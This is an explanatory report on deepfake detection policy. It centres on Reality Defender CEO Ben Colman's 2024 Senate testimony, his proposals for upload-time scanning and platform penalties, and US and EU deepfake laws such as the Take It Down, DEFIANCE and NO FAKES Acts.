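# Ben Colman on deepfake legislation and AI impersonation rules

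## Who Ben Colman is and what he has asked lawmakers to do

Ben Colman is the co-founder and chief executive of Reality Defender, a New York cybersecurity company that sells software for detecting deepfakes. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to convincingly show a person, real or invented, saying or doing something that did not happen. Since 2023, Colman and his company have pressed US lawmakers and regulators to act against this kind of impersonation, most visibly in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in April 2024. He wants online platforms to find deepfakes themselves instead of leaving the job to their users, and he thinks Washington has been slow to require this.

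Colman's background is in the business side of security. He led cybersecurity commercialisation at Goldman Sachs and worked with the partnerships team at Google, according to Reality Defender's *Press Kit* (2025), and he holds an MBA from NYU Stern. Enterprise AI World's *Accenture Helps Fight Deepfake Extortion Fraud and Disinformation* dates Reality Defender to 2021. Colman founded the company with Ali Shahriyari, its chief technology officer, and Gaurav Bharaj, who had become an adviser by 2025. Colman therefore speaks as an executive, and his explanations of how detection works mostly describe what his technical staff have built.

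### Reality Defender and its interest in a mandate

The product runs a customer's file or live stream through several AI models that look for signs of different generation techniques, then combines their results into a score. Most of the uses are corporate. Bank call centres screen callers for cloned voices, employers check that the person in a video interview is not using a deepfake of someone else's face, and newsrooms verify clips before they run them. Biometric Update's *Reality Defender brings web based deepfake protection to enterprise* also lists plugins for Zoom and Microsoft Teams and a tool for call centres. The company's press kit claims 99.99 percent accuracy at one global bank, but it does not name the bank and offers the case study only on request.

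Reality Defender does not sell to ordinary consumers. Colman defends this choice in *Deepfake Detection Is for Everyone*, arguing that if only some people could buy detection, only some would have access to the truth. He also thinks no one should have to check every post in a feed. He would rather put the detector inside the bank or the platform, where it protects people who never learn it is there. His business model and his policy both start from the premise that institutions should do the checking.

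Reality Defender's first large funding round reached $33 million in 2024, with the consultancy Accenture among the backers, Biometric Update reported in *Reality Defender expands series A to 33M integrated by Accenture*. In September 2026 the accounting firm KPMG took a minority stake and said it would build the company's technology into its own services, according to Burt (2026), in *KPMG investment in Reality Defender backs hiring spree to fight deepfakes*.

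Colman sells a deepfake detector, so he would gain commercially from a law that required platforms to use one. He has been open about this. In the hearing transcript, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025), he tells Senator Josh Hawley that regulation should "require the platforms themselves to use us", where "us" appears to mean the detection companies on the witness panel. Later in the session, he complains that some large technology companies have cut their spending on "software from any of us".

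The company had been even blunter a year earlier with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. On 16 August 2023, the FEC invited comments on a petition about deceptive AI in campaign advertising, according to its *Comments sought on amending regulation to include deliberately deceptive Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A day later, Reality Defender published *An Open Letter to the Federal Election Commission* (2023), which urged the agency to scan all political material and offered the company's own platform for the job. Reality Defender promised that the platform could "solve the deepfake problem for the FEC today, tomorrow, and always".

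Colman may still be right, and people who build detectors know things about deepfakes that senators do not. But when he says that detection is ready for every upload on a large platform, he is vouching for the kind of product he sells, so the claim needs support from people who do not sell it. His proposals to punish impersonators depend much less on how well his software works.

### What counts as a deepfake, and two ways to find one

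Colman has not always defined deepfakes the same way, which matters because a statute has to say what it covers. In written testimony for Reality Defender, he described them as "fully or partially AI-manipulated works" that mimic existing people or create new ones. When he spoke to the senators, he added that the media had to be made to spread disinformation or commit fraud. Only the written definition covers one of the benign uses he praised in that testimony, a hyper-realistic avatar that would let people with slow internet connections make video calls.

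Any definition that depends on the use of AI also excludes some familiar tricks. Senator Amy Klobuchar told the hearing about a real photograph of a rally, with her face circled in the background, into which someone had pasted "Defund the Police" signs. This required only ordinary editing. New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, said a human impressionist could have recorded the fake call from President Biden that reached voters in his state in January 2024.

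There are two broad ways to identify a deepfake. Provenance relies on marks or records attached to a file, such as watermarks or cryptographic signatures, that show where it came from. Zohaib Ahmed, whose company Resemble AI generates synthetic voices, gave the senators the example of a neural network that embeds an inaudible watermark in audio, which software can later read to establish the source. If the mark is present, this method gives a quick and fairly definite answer.

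Inference-based detection estimates how likely a media file is to be AI-made from the file alone, without relying on a mark. In *The Danger Of AI Deepfakes With Reality Defender CEO Ben Colman*, Witts lists background noise, compression and pixelation among the things Reality Defender's models examine. Colman gave the senators the example of one file that scores 95 percent and another that scores 62, and he called the score one signal among many that a platform can use to decide whether to block or flag something. Someone still has to choose the cut-off, so one platform might block the first file and only label the second, while another might let the second through.

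Colman favors inference because, he argues, provenance works only when people cooperate. He told the senators that when someone ignores the rules, the best case is an incorrect watermark that gives a false sense of security, and the worst case is no mark at all, as can happen with a voice cloned using open-source software. That seems right, but inference can also miss fakes and flag real content as fake. Rijul Gupta, who runs the rival detection company Deep Media, told the same hearing that it was critical not to call real things fake. He wanted to combine watermarks, cryptographic records and AI detection in layers. By the end, Colman conceded that no single solution was ever 100 percent.

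Under a notice-and-takedown rule, a platform must remove content only after someone reports it. The Take It Down Act, the 2025 federal law on sexual images shared without the subject's consent, follows this model and gives covered platforms 48 hours to act on a valid request, according to Inside Privacy's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Colman prefers upload-time detection, in which the platform scans a file when a user posts it, before others can see it.

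Section 230, a US statute, shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that this protection does not extend to AI and promoted a bill with Hawley to settle the question, while Senator Mazie Hirono wanted to move towards eliminating the protection. Colman asked for penalties on platforms that fail to stop deepfakes but did not mention Section 230, and Congress would have to reconcile any such penalty with the statute.

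### The hearing of 16 April 2024

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the session, which was about election deepfakes. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened by playing the fake Biden call, in which a cloned voice told New Hampshire residents not to vote in the state's primary. The general election was less than seven months away. The senators present were already sponsoring several bills, and they had clearly come to build a case for a vote.

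Besides Colman, the witnesses were Ahmed, Gupta and Scanlan. Three of the four ran companies that had built deepfake detectors, so the panel was unlikely to doubt that detection works. The witnesses disagreed about what to require. Ahmed wanted watermarks on all election-related audio and a public database of AI-generated election content. Scanlan, the only witness without a product, thought that national elections needed uniform federal rules but that state law enforcement should keep handling local incidents. He also emphasized teaching voters how elections run.

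Before his statement, Colman played three short audio clips that his company had prepared with Blumenthal's office and asked the room which were real. All three were fake. The official transcript does not include the words in the clips, but Blumenthal responded that anybody ought to know he was not a Royals fan. Presumably at least one clip had his cloned voice cheering for the Kansas City baseball team, which is from Hawley's home state.

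The demonstration was good theatre but modest evidence, since nobody counted the guesses and a vendor had chosen the clips. It did show that a careful listener can fail to tell a real voice from a fake, even when the voice is a colleague's, and that matters for policy. Colman testified that people with doctorates in AI, including his own experts, sometimes cannot tell either. If that is true, advice to look and listen closely will not protect many people. None of this shows that software can do better, since Colman never ran the clips through a detector in front of the senators.

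His statement then asked Congress to make platforms responsible for urgently detecting and removing dangerous deepfakes, and to penalise both the people who use them maliciously and the platforms that fail to stop their spread. Under questioning, he suggested a more modest start. He said other countries had begun with the bare minimum, a notice that something may be fake, and urged Congress to take "baby steps" because it had not yet taken any. Blumenthal agreed that the matter was urgent but declined to use the word "baby".

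### Interventions from 2023 to 2026

The testimony sits in the middle of a longer campaign:

- 17 August 2023: Reality Defender publishes its open letter, asking the FEC for proactive scanning and for fines.
- 25 February 2024: In Reality Defender's *How to Affordably Deepfake the President at Scale* (2024), the company answers the Biden robocall with a demand for action by platforms and phone companies.
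- 16 April 2024: Colman testifies to the Senate subcommittee.
- About May 2025: Colman, in *How a 10-Year State AI Regulation Ban Could Leave Deepfake Incidents Unchecked*, criticises a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws.
- 14 January 2026, updated 15 October: Colman (2026), in *The DEFIANCE Act*, explains a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue.
- 19 May 2026: Colman, in *The Take It Down Act is Only the Beginning*, asks for detection at upload on the day the 48-hour removal duty takes effect.

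The moratorium article is undated, but in it Colman discusses House budget language that Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) described as a draft on 14 May 2025. The FEC letter has no individual signature, and its writer describes leaving some of the largest social media platforms to join Reality Defender's researchers, which does not sound like Colman, who co-founded the company. The letter is more safely treated as the company's position than as Colman's own words.

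Over three years, Colman's main subject shifted from campaigns and voters to sexual images by 2026. In nearly all of his texts, he emphasizes detection before the damage is done.

### The separate demands

Colman has asked lawmakers to do several things about deepfakes, and a reader can accept some of these requests and reject others.

Colman's main request is for a federal law requiring large platforms to scan for AI-made media at upload. He presents this as an addition to the checks they already run for violence, child sexual abuse material and copyrighted songs.

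He also wants penalties for people who use deepfakes maliciously, scaled to the severity of the offence. He would extend these penalties to platforms that let the material spread, which is a much bigger step because it punishes a company for failing to catch something a stranger made.

Colman also backed a Senate bill against deceptive AI in federal campaigns, and his company asked the Federal Election Commission to check what candidates and parties themselves put out.

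Phone companies are relevant because robocalls don't pass through social media platforms. Within days of the Biden call, Reality Defender complained in *The Deepfake Election is Already Here* (2024) that carriers had not widely deployed systems to block fake voices as they block spam calls. A month later, the company wanted the law to require carriers to act.

Finally, Colman wants Congress to legislate faster than the technology changes, and to leave states free to act in the meantime. The second request conflicts with broad preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. But in 2024 he also told the senators that a patchwork of state laws was itself a challenge, and that most states had no such laws.

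## A duty on platforms to detect and label deepfakes

Under Colman's main proposal, a platform would scan and score each upload before publishing it. Depending on the score, the platform would publish the file as normal, add a warning, limit its spread or block it. If a dangerous deepfake got through, the platform would face a penalty.

Colman has given different answers about what a platform should do when a scan returns a high score, and he has not said what counts as failure.

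### Removal, warning or blocking

In his written testimony for Reality Defender, Colman urged Congress to mandate "the removal and expulsion" of dangerous deepfakes. He objected to leaving the problem as "yet another chore and decision" for the average American. Under questioning, he called a warning the "bare minimum", though platforms would have to do much less to label deepfakes than to remove them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he told Klobuchar that people could then decide whether they wanted to see the material, which would leave them with much of the chore he had objected to.

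Colman set a different minimum in May 2026, on the day platforms' duties under the Take It Down Act began. He wrote that federal law must require detection of synthetic intimate imagery at upload "as the bare minimum", but two sentences later he called the same requirement the ceiling. This demand is stricter than a warning label but covers a much smaller class of material than the election fakes, fraud and propaganda he discussed in 2024.

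Read charitably, Colman wants a staged approach, and he did use the word "stepwise" with the senators. But removing a file should require stronger proof than labeling it, because a mistaken warning is an irritation, while a mistaken removal takes down somebody's lawful speech. He also wants dangerous files removed, but his software only estimates whether AI made a file. Someone has to judge separately whether it is dangerous, which depends on who it shows, what it claims and whether it is a joke.

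### Self-labels, community notes and watermarks

Colman has little faith in relying on users to disclose or report deepfakes. In *Why TikTok's New Deepfake Policy Falls Short*, he compared TikTok's request that users declare their AI-made videos to asking criminals to disclose their crimes. He also expected untrained users to report genuine videos as fake, sometimes deliberately.

He objects less to labels when a penalty backs them. He spoke approvingly to the senators about Google, his former employer, which he said required uploaders to declare AI media and might close the accounts of people who lied. Google can only punish a false declaration if it discovers one, so this approach still requires some form of detection.

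Community Notes, a feature on X (formerly Twitter), lets contributors attach context to misleading posts. Reality Defender's *Crowdsourcing Deepfake Flagging on Twitter* (2023) argued that notes arrive after a fake has gone viral and reach fewer people than the fake did. Colman told Hawley that the notes only have an effect once people have shared something 100 million times. This was surely an exaggeration, but a correction that depends on volunteers noticing a post will usually come after some people have believed it.

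In *The Inadequacy of Deepfake Watermarking*, Colman argued that bad actors can avoid watermarks, that information about an image's history does not establish whether someone altered it, and that ordinary users may struggle to interpret that information. He still held these views in February 2026. AI Foundation's *Does Big Tech Actually Care About Fighting AI Slop?* (2026) quotes him calling it "the absolute wrong assumption" that malicious content comes from only a few specific tools.

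This is a good argument against relying on watermarks alone, but his fellow witnesses were not proposing that. Gupta's layered approach, which he called defence in depth, also included a database of digital fingerprints of known harmful files. Another layer was "AI poisoning", which alters a photograph so that an AI tool produces garbage when someone tries to turn it into a nude. He wanted duties on the companies that make generative AI as well as on platforms.

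Ahmed emphasised tracing, and described an audio watermark that survives when a developer trains a new model on the marked recordings, so investigators can tell from the model's output where its training data came from. Blumenthal saw this as a possible deterrent. The watermark could help to find the person or company behind a fake, which a probability score cannot do, but it would do little to stop the fake from reaching an audience.

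Duties on AI developers look especially useful when the same person or company controls both the developer and the platform. Colman (2026), in *How to Win the War Against AI Slop*, complained that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had generated millions of non-consensual images that spread on X, which Musk also controls. Nobody needed to infer where those images came from, and xAI could have blocked the requests or marked the output.

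Gupta also raised a problem that Colman did not answer at the hearing. People often share fake nudes on WhatsApp and similar services, where end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company cannot scan it. A law could require detection on the user's phone before encryption, but that would be far more intrusive than checking public uploads.

### The fake explosion at the Pentagon

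Colman cited an image that appeared to show an explosion at the Pentagon. He told the senators that it was shared millions of times before Community Notes flagged it, because no regulation required platforms to scan for it at upload. By then, he said, it had caused "a $100 billion flash crash".

The dollar figure is about right. The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell about 0.3 percent on the morning of 22 May 2023, according to a Bloomberg report carried in the Los Angeles Times, *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). Eight days later, Fortune (2023) reported that the index's 9.5 percent rise that year had added $2.98 trillion, which implies a total value of roughly $34 trillion. A 0.3 percent fall is therefore about $100 billion. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023) repeated a claim of $500 billion, but that would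 have required a fall of around 1.5 percent.

The term "flash crash" is harder to defend. The index recovered quickly. Deccan Herald's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* describes a ten-minute dip and quotes a market analyst, Pat O'Hare, who thought the decline was small for such apparently bad news.

To prevent what followed, a scan would have had to catch the image on Facebook, where it first appeared, before it reached Twitter. Colman said his company detected it through frequency domain analysis, which breaks an image into coarse and fine detail to make certain patterns easier to see. He did not say how quickly, or what score the image received. People also spotted the fake fairly quickly. A researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat pointed out that a fence in the picture melted into the crowd barriers, and PolitiFact's Kertscher found that local authorities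 had debunked the report within 20 minutes. But the market moved during those minutes, which supports Colman's argument about speed.

### What the law on abuse imagery and copyright requires

Colman's main legal argument is that platforms already have to detect other kinds of material. He told Hawley that YouTube checks uploads for underage imagery and for the latest Drake song "because of regulations". In May 2026 he wrote that federal law requires platforms to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

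The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), section 2258A, requires a platform that obtains actual knowledge of apparent CSAM to report it to the CyberTipline, a national reporting centre. But under subsection (f), nothing in the section requires a provider to monitor its users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for such material. Congress replaced the single word "seek" with those verbs in 2018, so lawmakers evidently considered scanning and declined to require it. The exemption was still in the U.S. Code in January 2026, alongside fines of up to $1 million for large platforms that repeatedly and wilfully fail to report material they know about.

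Copyright law has a similar structure. Section 512 of title 17 of the U.S. Code protects online services from damages over their users' infringement if the services meet certain conditions, such as having a policy for terminating repeat infringers. Under subsection (m), this protection does not depend on a service monitoring for infringement, except as part of "standard technical measures" that copyright owners and services have developed by broad consensus. Courts have put the burden of monitoring on copyright holders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*.

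Still, much of Colman's argument holds. Large platforms already check uploads before publishing them, so checking for deepfakes at that point is practical. The law also plausibly encourages such checks by penalizing platforms that ignore abuse and piracy. But Colman is asking Congress to create a general federal duty to scan, for which there is no precedent.

He is also asking for detection that is harder than many existing checks, which compare an upload with something already known. Ahmed gave the example of NFL footage, which he said YouTube can stop at upload because the broadcast carries a watermark. Hash-matching, which Colman cites as a template, compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of already identified files. A newly made deepfake has no earlier copy to match, so the platform must estimate whether it is fake.

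Hawley raised a more basic objection, that platforms were awash in real CSAM despite their current checks. He said his committee had heard "mountainous evidence" of this, and he wanted ordinary people to be able to sue the companies that produce or host such content. He argued that Instagram would adopt all kinds of new technology if it feared a billion-dollar jury verdict. The evidence he cited makes Colman's 2026 description of upload detection as "a closed door" look optimistic, although there might be much more abuse imagery without scanning.

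### How errors add up

Suppose, for illustration, that users upload 10 million files, of which 10,000 (0.1 percent) are harmful deepfakes, and that a detector catches 98 percent of the deepfakes and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other files. Ahmed claimed 98 percent accuracy for his company's detector, but a single accuracy figure does not give separate rates for missed fakes and false alarms.

The detector correctly flags 9,800 harmful files and misses 200. It also flags 2 percent of the other 9,990,000 files, which is 199,800 false alarms. Fewer than 5 percent of its flags are right, even though its error rate is small, because innocent files far outnumber harmful deepfakes.

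The outcome is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Share of uploads that are targets | Targets caught | False alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 98% | 2% | 9,800 | 199,800 | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 0.1% | 9,800 | 9,990 | 49.5% |
| 0.1% | 99.99% | 0.01% | 9,999 | 999 | 90.9% |
| 50% | 98% | 2% | 4,900,000 | 100,000 | 98% |

The third row shows the results if the 99.99 percent accuracy that Reality Defender claims at one unnamed bank held on a public platform, for both false alarms and missed deepfakes. There is no good reason to assume this, since a bank's calls are much less varied than everything people post online.

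The last row assumes a very different rate of fakes. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports an estimate by Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, that half of widely viewed internet content is fake. If half of uploads were also fake, most flags would be correct. But Farid's estimate is about what people view, and fake content includes much more than harmful deepfakes. Even if a detector correctly labelled millions of harmless AI videos, the platform would still have to find the dangerous ones.

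Colman describes a score as one signal among many, which is more careful than his proposed mandate. Extra signals can help a great deal. If the platform in the first row ran a second check with the same error rates, and the two checks made unrelated mistakes, about 71 percent of the files flagged by both would be harmful. In practice, detectors may well misclassify the same blurry or heavily compressed files. Some of the best additional evidence, such as user reports and unusual patterns of sharing, does not exist until after upload.

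So a warning or a temporary limit on sharing seems easier to justify than automatic removal. If Congress fined platforms for every missed deepfake but not for mistaken removals, platforms would have a reason to lower the cut-off and block more lawful material. A penalty for refusing to run a reasonable detection system would create less of this pressure.

### Colman's commercial interest

Colman asked Congress to require platforms "to use us", and his watermarking article similarly ends "We are that solution". Steinhardt's *Deepfake Detection Starts at the Top* lists platforms among the organisations Reality Defender already works with. The conflict of interest also affects Colman's criticism of watermarks and user reports, which compete with what he sells.

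The criticism may still be right. Gupta, a competitor, agreed that ordinary watermarking solves little, but he also sells detection. Academic researchers with no detector to sell offer better support, and they share Colman's concern about making victims do the work.

None of the three vendors gave the senators a figure for false alarms during their oral testimony, although Gupta said his company's rate was "very, very low". Before requiring detection, Congress would need independent tests on the compressed, cropped and edited media that people actually upload. It could then set a performance standard and let platforms meet it with their own software or anyone else's.

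Reality Defender has set up an ethics committee whose members include Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, according to Biometric Update's *New Reality Defender Ethics Committee not mere theater, says CEO*. The committee may improve the company's conduct, but it does not replace published test results.

### The Take It Down Act as a floor

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare for its removal duties. The act covers real and AI-made intimate images. A person who wants an image removed must sign a request, identify the image, state a good-faith belief that it was shared without consent and provide contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and identical copies of it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rule, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

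Colman considers this a minimum. The time limit starts only after someone has posted the image and the victim has learned of it and filed a request. By then others may have saved it or posted it elsewhere, and the victim has to file another request for each new site. He describes the survivor as "a permanent moderator of their own image".

Qiwei Li, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes much the same point. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes an audit in which Li and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nudes of fictional people on X. They reported half as copyright infringement and half under X's policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of the others during the three-week study.

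This was a small test of one platform, but the gap is very large. It supports Colman's view that voluntary policies are not enough, and suggests that a legally backed request can get fast results without new detection technology. Li thinks the Act could fix the platform's failure to respond but still leave survivors to search for images, report them and check whether they have come back.

Early signs on compliance were mixed. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, checked 16 apps and platforms between 12 and 19 May 2026. It found a way to report synthetic intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some of the forms were hard to find, and Bluesky appeared to require an account. The review could not show whether platforms would act on the requests in time.

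Detecting AI images at upload would help with some of this, but a detector cannot tell whether an adult consented to an image, and an accurate one would pass a genuine photograph that a former partner posted for revenge. On a service that bans nudity, a nudity filter could block both real and AI-generated nudes without distinguishing between them. For repeat uploads, matching against known images is better suited. Meta told Indicator that it already uses hashing to remove identical copies of known adult images and block new uploads of them. Requiring more platforms to do this would spare victims some repeat reporting without requiring software to assess every new image.

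Critics worry that even the existing law will lead platforms to remove too much. Rosenfeld and Myers (2025) point out in *2025 Take It Down Act* that platforms need not verify a claim or the claimant's identity. Unlike the copyright system, the Act has no process for restoring wrongly removed content and no penalty for knowingly false requests. It also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith.

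Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that these incentives create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She worries about malicious reports against trans people, sex workers and political speech that the administration dislikes. Upload scanning would avoid false complaints, but it would rely on an error-prone score instead. If Congress kept the same one-sided incentives, platforms would still have good reason to block first. A workable rule would at least need to require platforms to tell users why they blocked a file and offer a quick appeal.

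### Europe's duties on AI providers and users

In 2024 Colman named the European Commission among the authorities whose first step was a notice that something may be fake. The European Union's labelling rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026, put the main burden on AI providers and deployers rather than on platforms. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes providers, which supply AI systems and must mark AI-generated output, from deployers, which use those systems and must disclose deepfakes. Dynamis LLP's *August Is Upon Us* (2026) notes that systems already on the EU market received a concession.

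According to Lewis Silkin, the disclosure duty requires a clear label that people can see or otherwise perceive when they first encounter the content. An invisible watermark does not satisfy this duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of global annual turnover, whichever is higher. A code of practice explains how companies can comply, but eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* (2026) describes it as voluntary.

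These rules depend on cooperation, which Colman thinks bad actors will withhold. They should still capture much ordinary commercial AI content, because established companies have reason to fear the fines, but an anonymous fraudster using open-source software has much less reason to comply. The rules also exempt personal use, which may leave out some of the teenagers who make fake nudes of their classmates.

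According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the European code encourages AI providers to help make detection available inside platforms, while China extends marking and labelling duties to platforms and end users. China's system therefore assigns responsibility in a way that is closer to Colman's proposal. Colman cited China's rules as more advanced than America's, but Gupta warned the senators against copying China's state-driven approach.

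It is also unclear how much labels help. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) describes studies in which labels made people more sceptical and less willing to share articles. In another experiment, people kept relying on information from a deepfake video after being told it was fictional. Labels may also lead audiences to assume that unlabelled content is real, which would make the fakes that detectors miss more convincing.

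## Penalties for impersonation and rules for elections

Colman also wants the law to punish people who use deepfakes to deceive or abuse, whether or not a platform detects the fake. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he asked for "real penalties" for bad actors and the platforms that fail to stop them. A platform that misses a fake usually has no intent to deceive, unlike the person who made it.

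### Minnesota's graded penalties

Colman wanted federal penalties to reflect the severity of the offence, "as the State of Minnesota has done". Minnesota's 2023 statute, section 609.771, makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without their consent in the run-up to an election, with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. An ordinary first offence carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. The maximum rises to 364 days and $3,000 if the offender meant to cause violence or bodily harm, and to five years and $10,000 for a second conviction within five years. Legislators later added that a convicted candidate forfeits the nomination or office.

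Minnesota grades the offence by intent and criminal record, not by how many people a deepfake fooled. This seems sensible, because prosecutors could rarely prove that a recording changed anyone's vote. But the statute doesn't require platforms to look for deepfakes, so it is a model for only one of the two penalties Colman wants.

He also wanted tougher treatment of sexual deepfakes of children. He told Senator Sheldon Whitehouse that boys who made fake nudes of their classmates were often breaking school rules but no local law, so they would be suspended rather than arrested. In his view, any nude image of an underage person is effectively child sexual abuse material, "whether it's real or fake".

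The federal definition of child pornography, in section 2256 of title 18, already includes an image altered so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Nudity alone does not meet that definition, which is why a parent's photograph of a child in the bath is legal. Colman's version is therefore too broad as a legal rule, although many images made with "nudify" apps would probably meet the existing definition. The harder problem is that many offenders are children themselves, so a law graded by severity would need to separate a 15-year-old who shares one image from an adult who sells thousands.

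### The DEFIANCE Act

The Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits (DEFIANCE) Act would give victims of sexual deepfakes a right to sue in federal court. It applies to sexually explicit images of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not tell from authentic ones. Colman says victims could sue the person who made the forgery, anyone who distributed it, and anyone who knowingly held it with intent to distribute it. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page tracking where members of Congress stand on the bill, also lists people who requested and received the image.

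The victim would have to show that the defendant knew there was no consent or recklessly ignored whether there was. Labelling the image as fake would be no defence. A clear label removes much of the deception in an election deepfake, but a sexual deepfake humiliates the person in it even when every viewer knows it is fake. The "bare minimum" warning that Colman suggested to the senators would therefore do little for the victim.

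Colman describes damages of up to $150,000, or up to $250,000 in cases that also involve sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Semblen gives these as fixed sums, with actual damages, including the defendant's profits, as the alternative. A fixed sum would spare victims from having to put a dollar value on the harm. They would have ten years to sue, starting once they had both found out about the image and turned 18. Courts could let victims use a pseudonym and could order defendants to delete the images.

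The bill has met less resistance in the Senate than in the House, but it has still met some. On 12 June 2024, Senator Dick Durbin asked to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Senator Cynthia Lummis objected (Congressional Record, 2024). She thought the bill was too broad and could expose platforms to many lawsuits even if they were trying in good faith to remove deepfakes. Section 230 would normally protect platforms from such suits over their users' posts, and Colman says the current bill does not make them liable.

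The Senate passed the bill that July. In *The DEFIANCE Act and Combatting Nonconsensual Deepfakes*, Colman called this a crucial step and hoped the House would follow. The House did not pass it, and the bill expired at the end of that Congress. The Senate passed a new version by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026.

In October, Colman wrote that the House companion bill had been in the Judiciary Committee since May 2025 without a hearing or markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill. He listed a markup as the first of three steps for the bill to become law. But as of 2 December, according to Semblen, the House was holding the Senate's bill at its desk, so House leaders could put it to a vote without waiting for the committee.

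*Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says that the decision rests with Speaker Mike Johnson, and that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before its December break. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays a report that the bill was delayed because Republican leaders did not want Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, its lead House sponsor, to have a win before a possible presidential run in 2028. This account of their motives is second-hand and deserves some caution.

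Colman supports the bill but has two reservations. The first is that a lawsuit comes after the harm. A court can award money but cannot retrieve every copy of an image. Nobody could sue one at a time over as many deepfakes as Paris Hilton reports. Hilton, who returned to the Capitol in November to lobby for the bill, says there are more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026).

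Colman's other reservation is that a victim needs someone to sue. A subpoena may identify an account but not the person behind it, and he warns that in such cases the right to sue "exists only on paper".

The second reservation seems stronger to me than the first would be on its own, because the prospect of paying $150,000 could deter some people from making an image at all, but only if they expect to be caught. The bill would probably work best against former partners, classmates and colleagues, whom victims can often identify, although a teenage classmate is unlikely to have $150,000.

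### The NO FAKES Act

The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act would cover far more than sexual images. Donaldson (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that it would create a federal intellectual property right letting every individual control the use of their voice and likeness in digital replicas. People and companies that distribute an unauthorised replica would be liable. A platform would be liable for hosting one if it knew the person depicted had not authorised it, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026).

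This is a limited version of the platform penalty Colman asked for, because a company would be penalized for ignoring a fake it knew about but not for failing to detect one. Making the right a form of intellectual property also helps the bill's supporters in practice, because Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law.

Trendacosta (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *Tell Congress* that the NO FAKES bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms. The sponsors had already added a counter-notice procedure, which lets users contest a removal, and the bill excludes some replicas on First Amendment grounds. The Take It Down Act has no comparable way to restore lawful material, so NO FAKES has the stronger safeguard on this point.

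Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported the committee's unanimous approval of the bill on 18 June 2026. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites Politico.

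Colman does not appear to have taken a public position on NO FAKES. Blumenthal praised the bill in his opening statement at the 2024 hearing, but Colman did not mention it in his prepared testimony or in his articles on the DEFIANCE Act. Reality Defender is not among the many endorsers on Blackburn's list, which includes YouTube, TikTok, OpenAI and Hive, another company that sells deepfake detection.

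### The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act

Colman did endorse an election bill from Klobuchar and Hawley. The version they introduced in September 2023, S. 2770, would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The media would have to give a reasonable person a false belief about what the candidate said or did, or a fundamentally different impression from the original recording.

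The bill exempts satire and parody. It also exempts broadcasters and publications that show a deepfake in news coverage, if they make clear that it is fake or that its authenticity is in doubt. A candidate whose voice or likeness appears in a banned deepfake could ask a court to stop its distribution and could sue for damages. The candidate would have to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

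In his written testimony for Reality Defender, Colman said the bill could have "tangible consequences" for people who use deepfakes to disrupt democracy and for the platforms that carry them. The bill's text gives little support for the claim about platforms. It does not require them to scan, label or remove anything, and it sets no separate penalty for them. A platform could in theory count as an "entity" that distributes a deepfake, but a candidate would have to show that it did so knowingly and with the required purpose, and would then have to overcome Section 230, which the bill does not amend.

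Colman's spoken statement was more accurate. He called the bill a great start and said Congress could "go further" by penalising bad actors and platforms. Klobuchar described a more modest effect, saying platforms could point to a federal law when they decided to take down a deepfake.

The bill also does not cover some of the attacks that worry Colman most. He told Klobuchar to expect live, personalised fakes, such as a call in a boss's cloned voice telling an employee to come into the office early on election day, or a fake message telling an election official that a precinct had moved. Neither the boss nor the official is a candidate, so neither could sue under the bill for the use of their voice.

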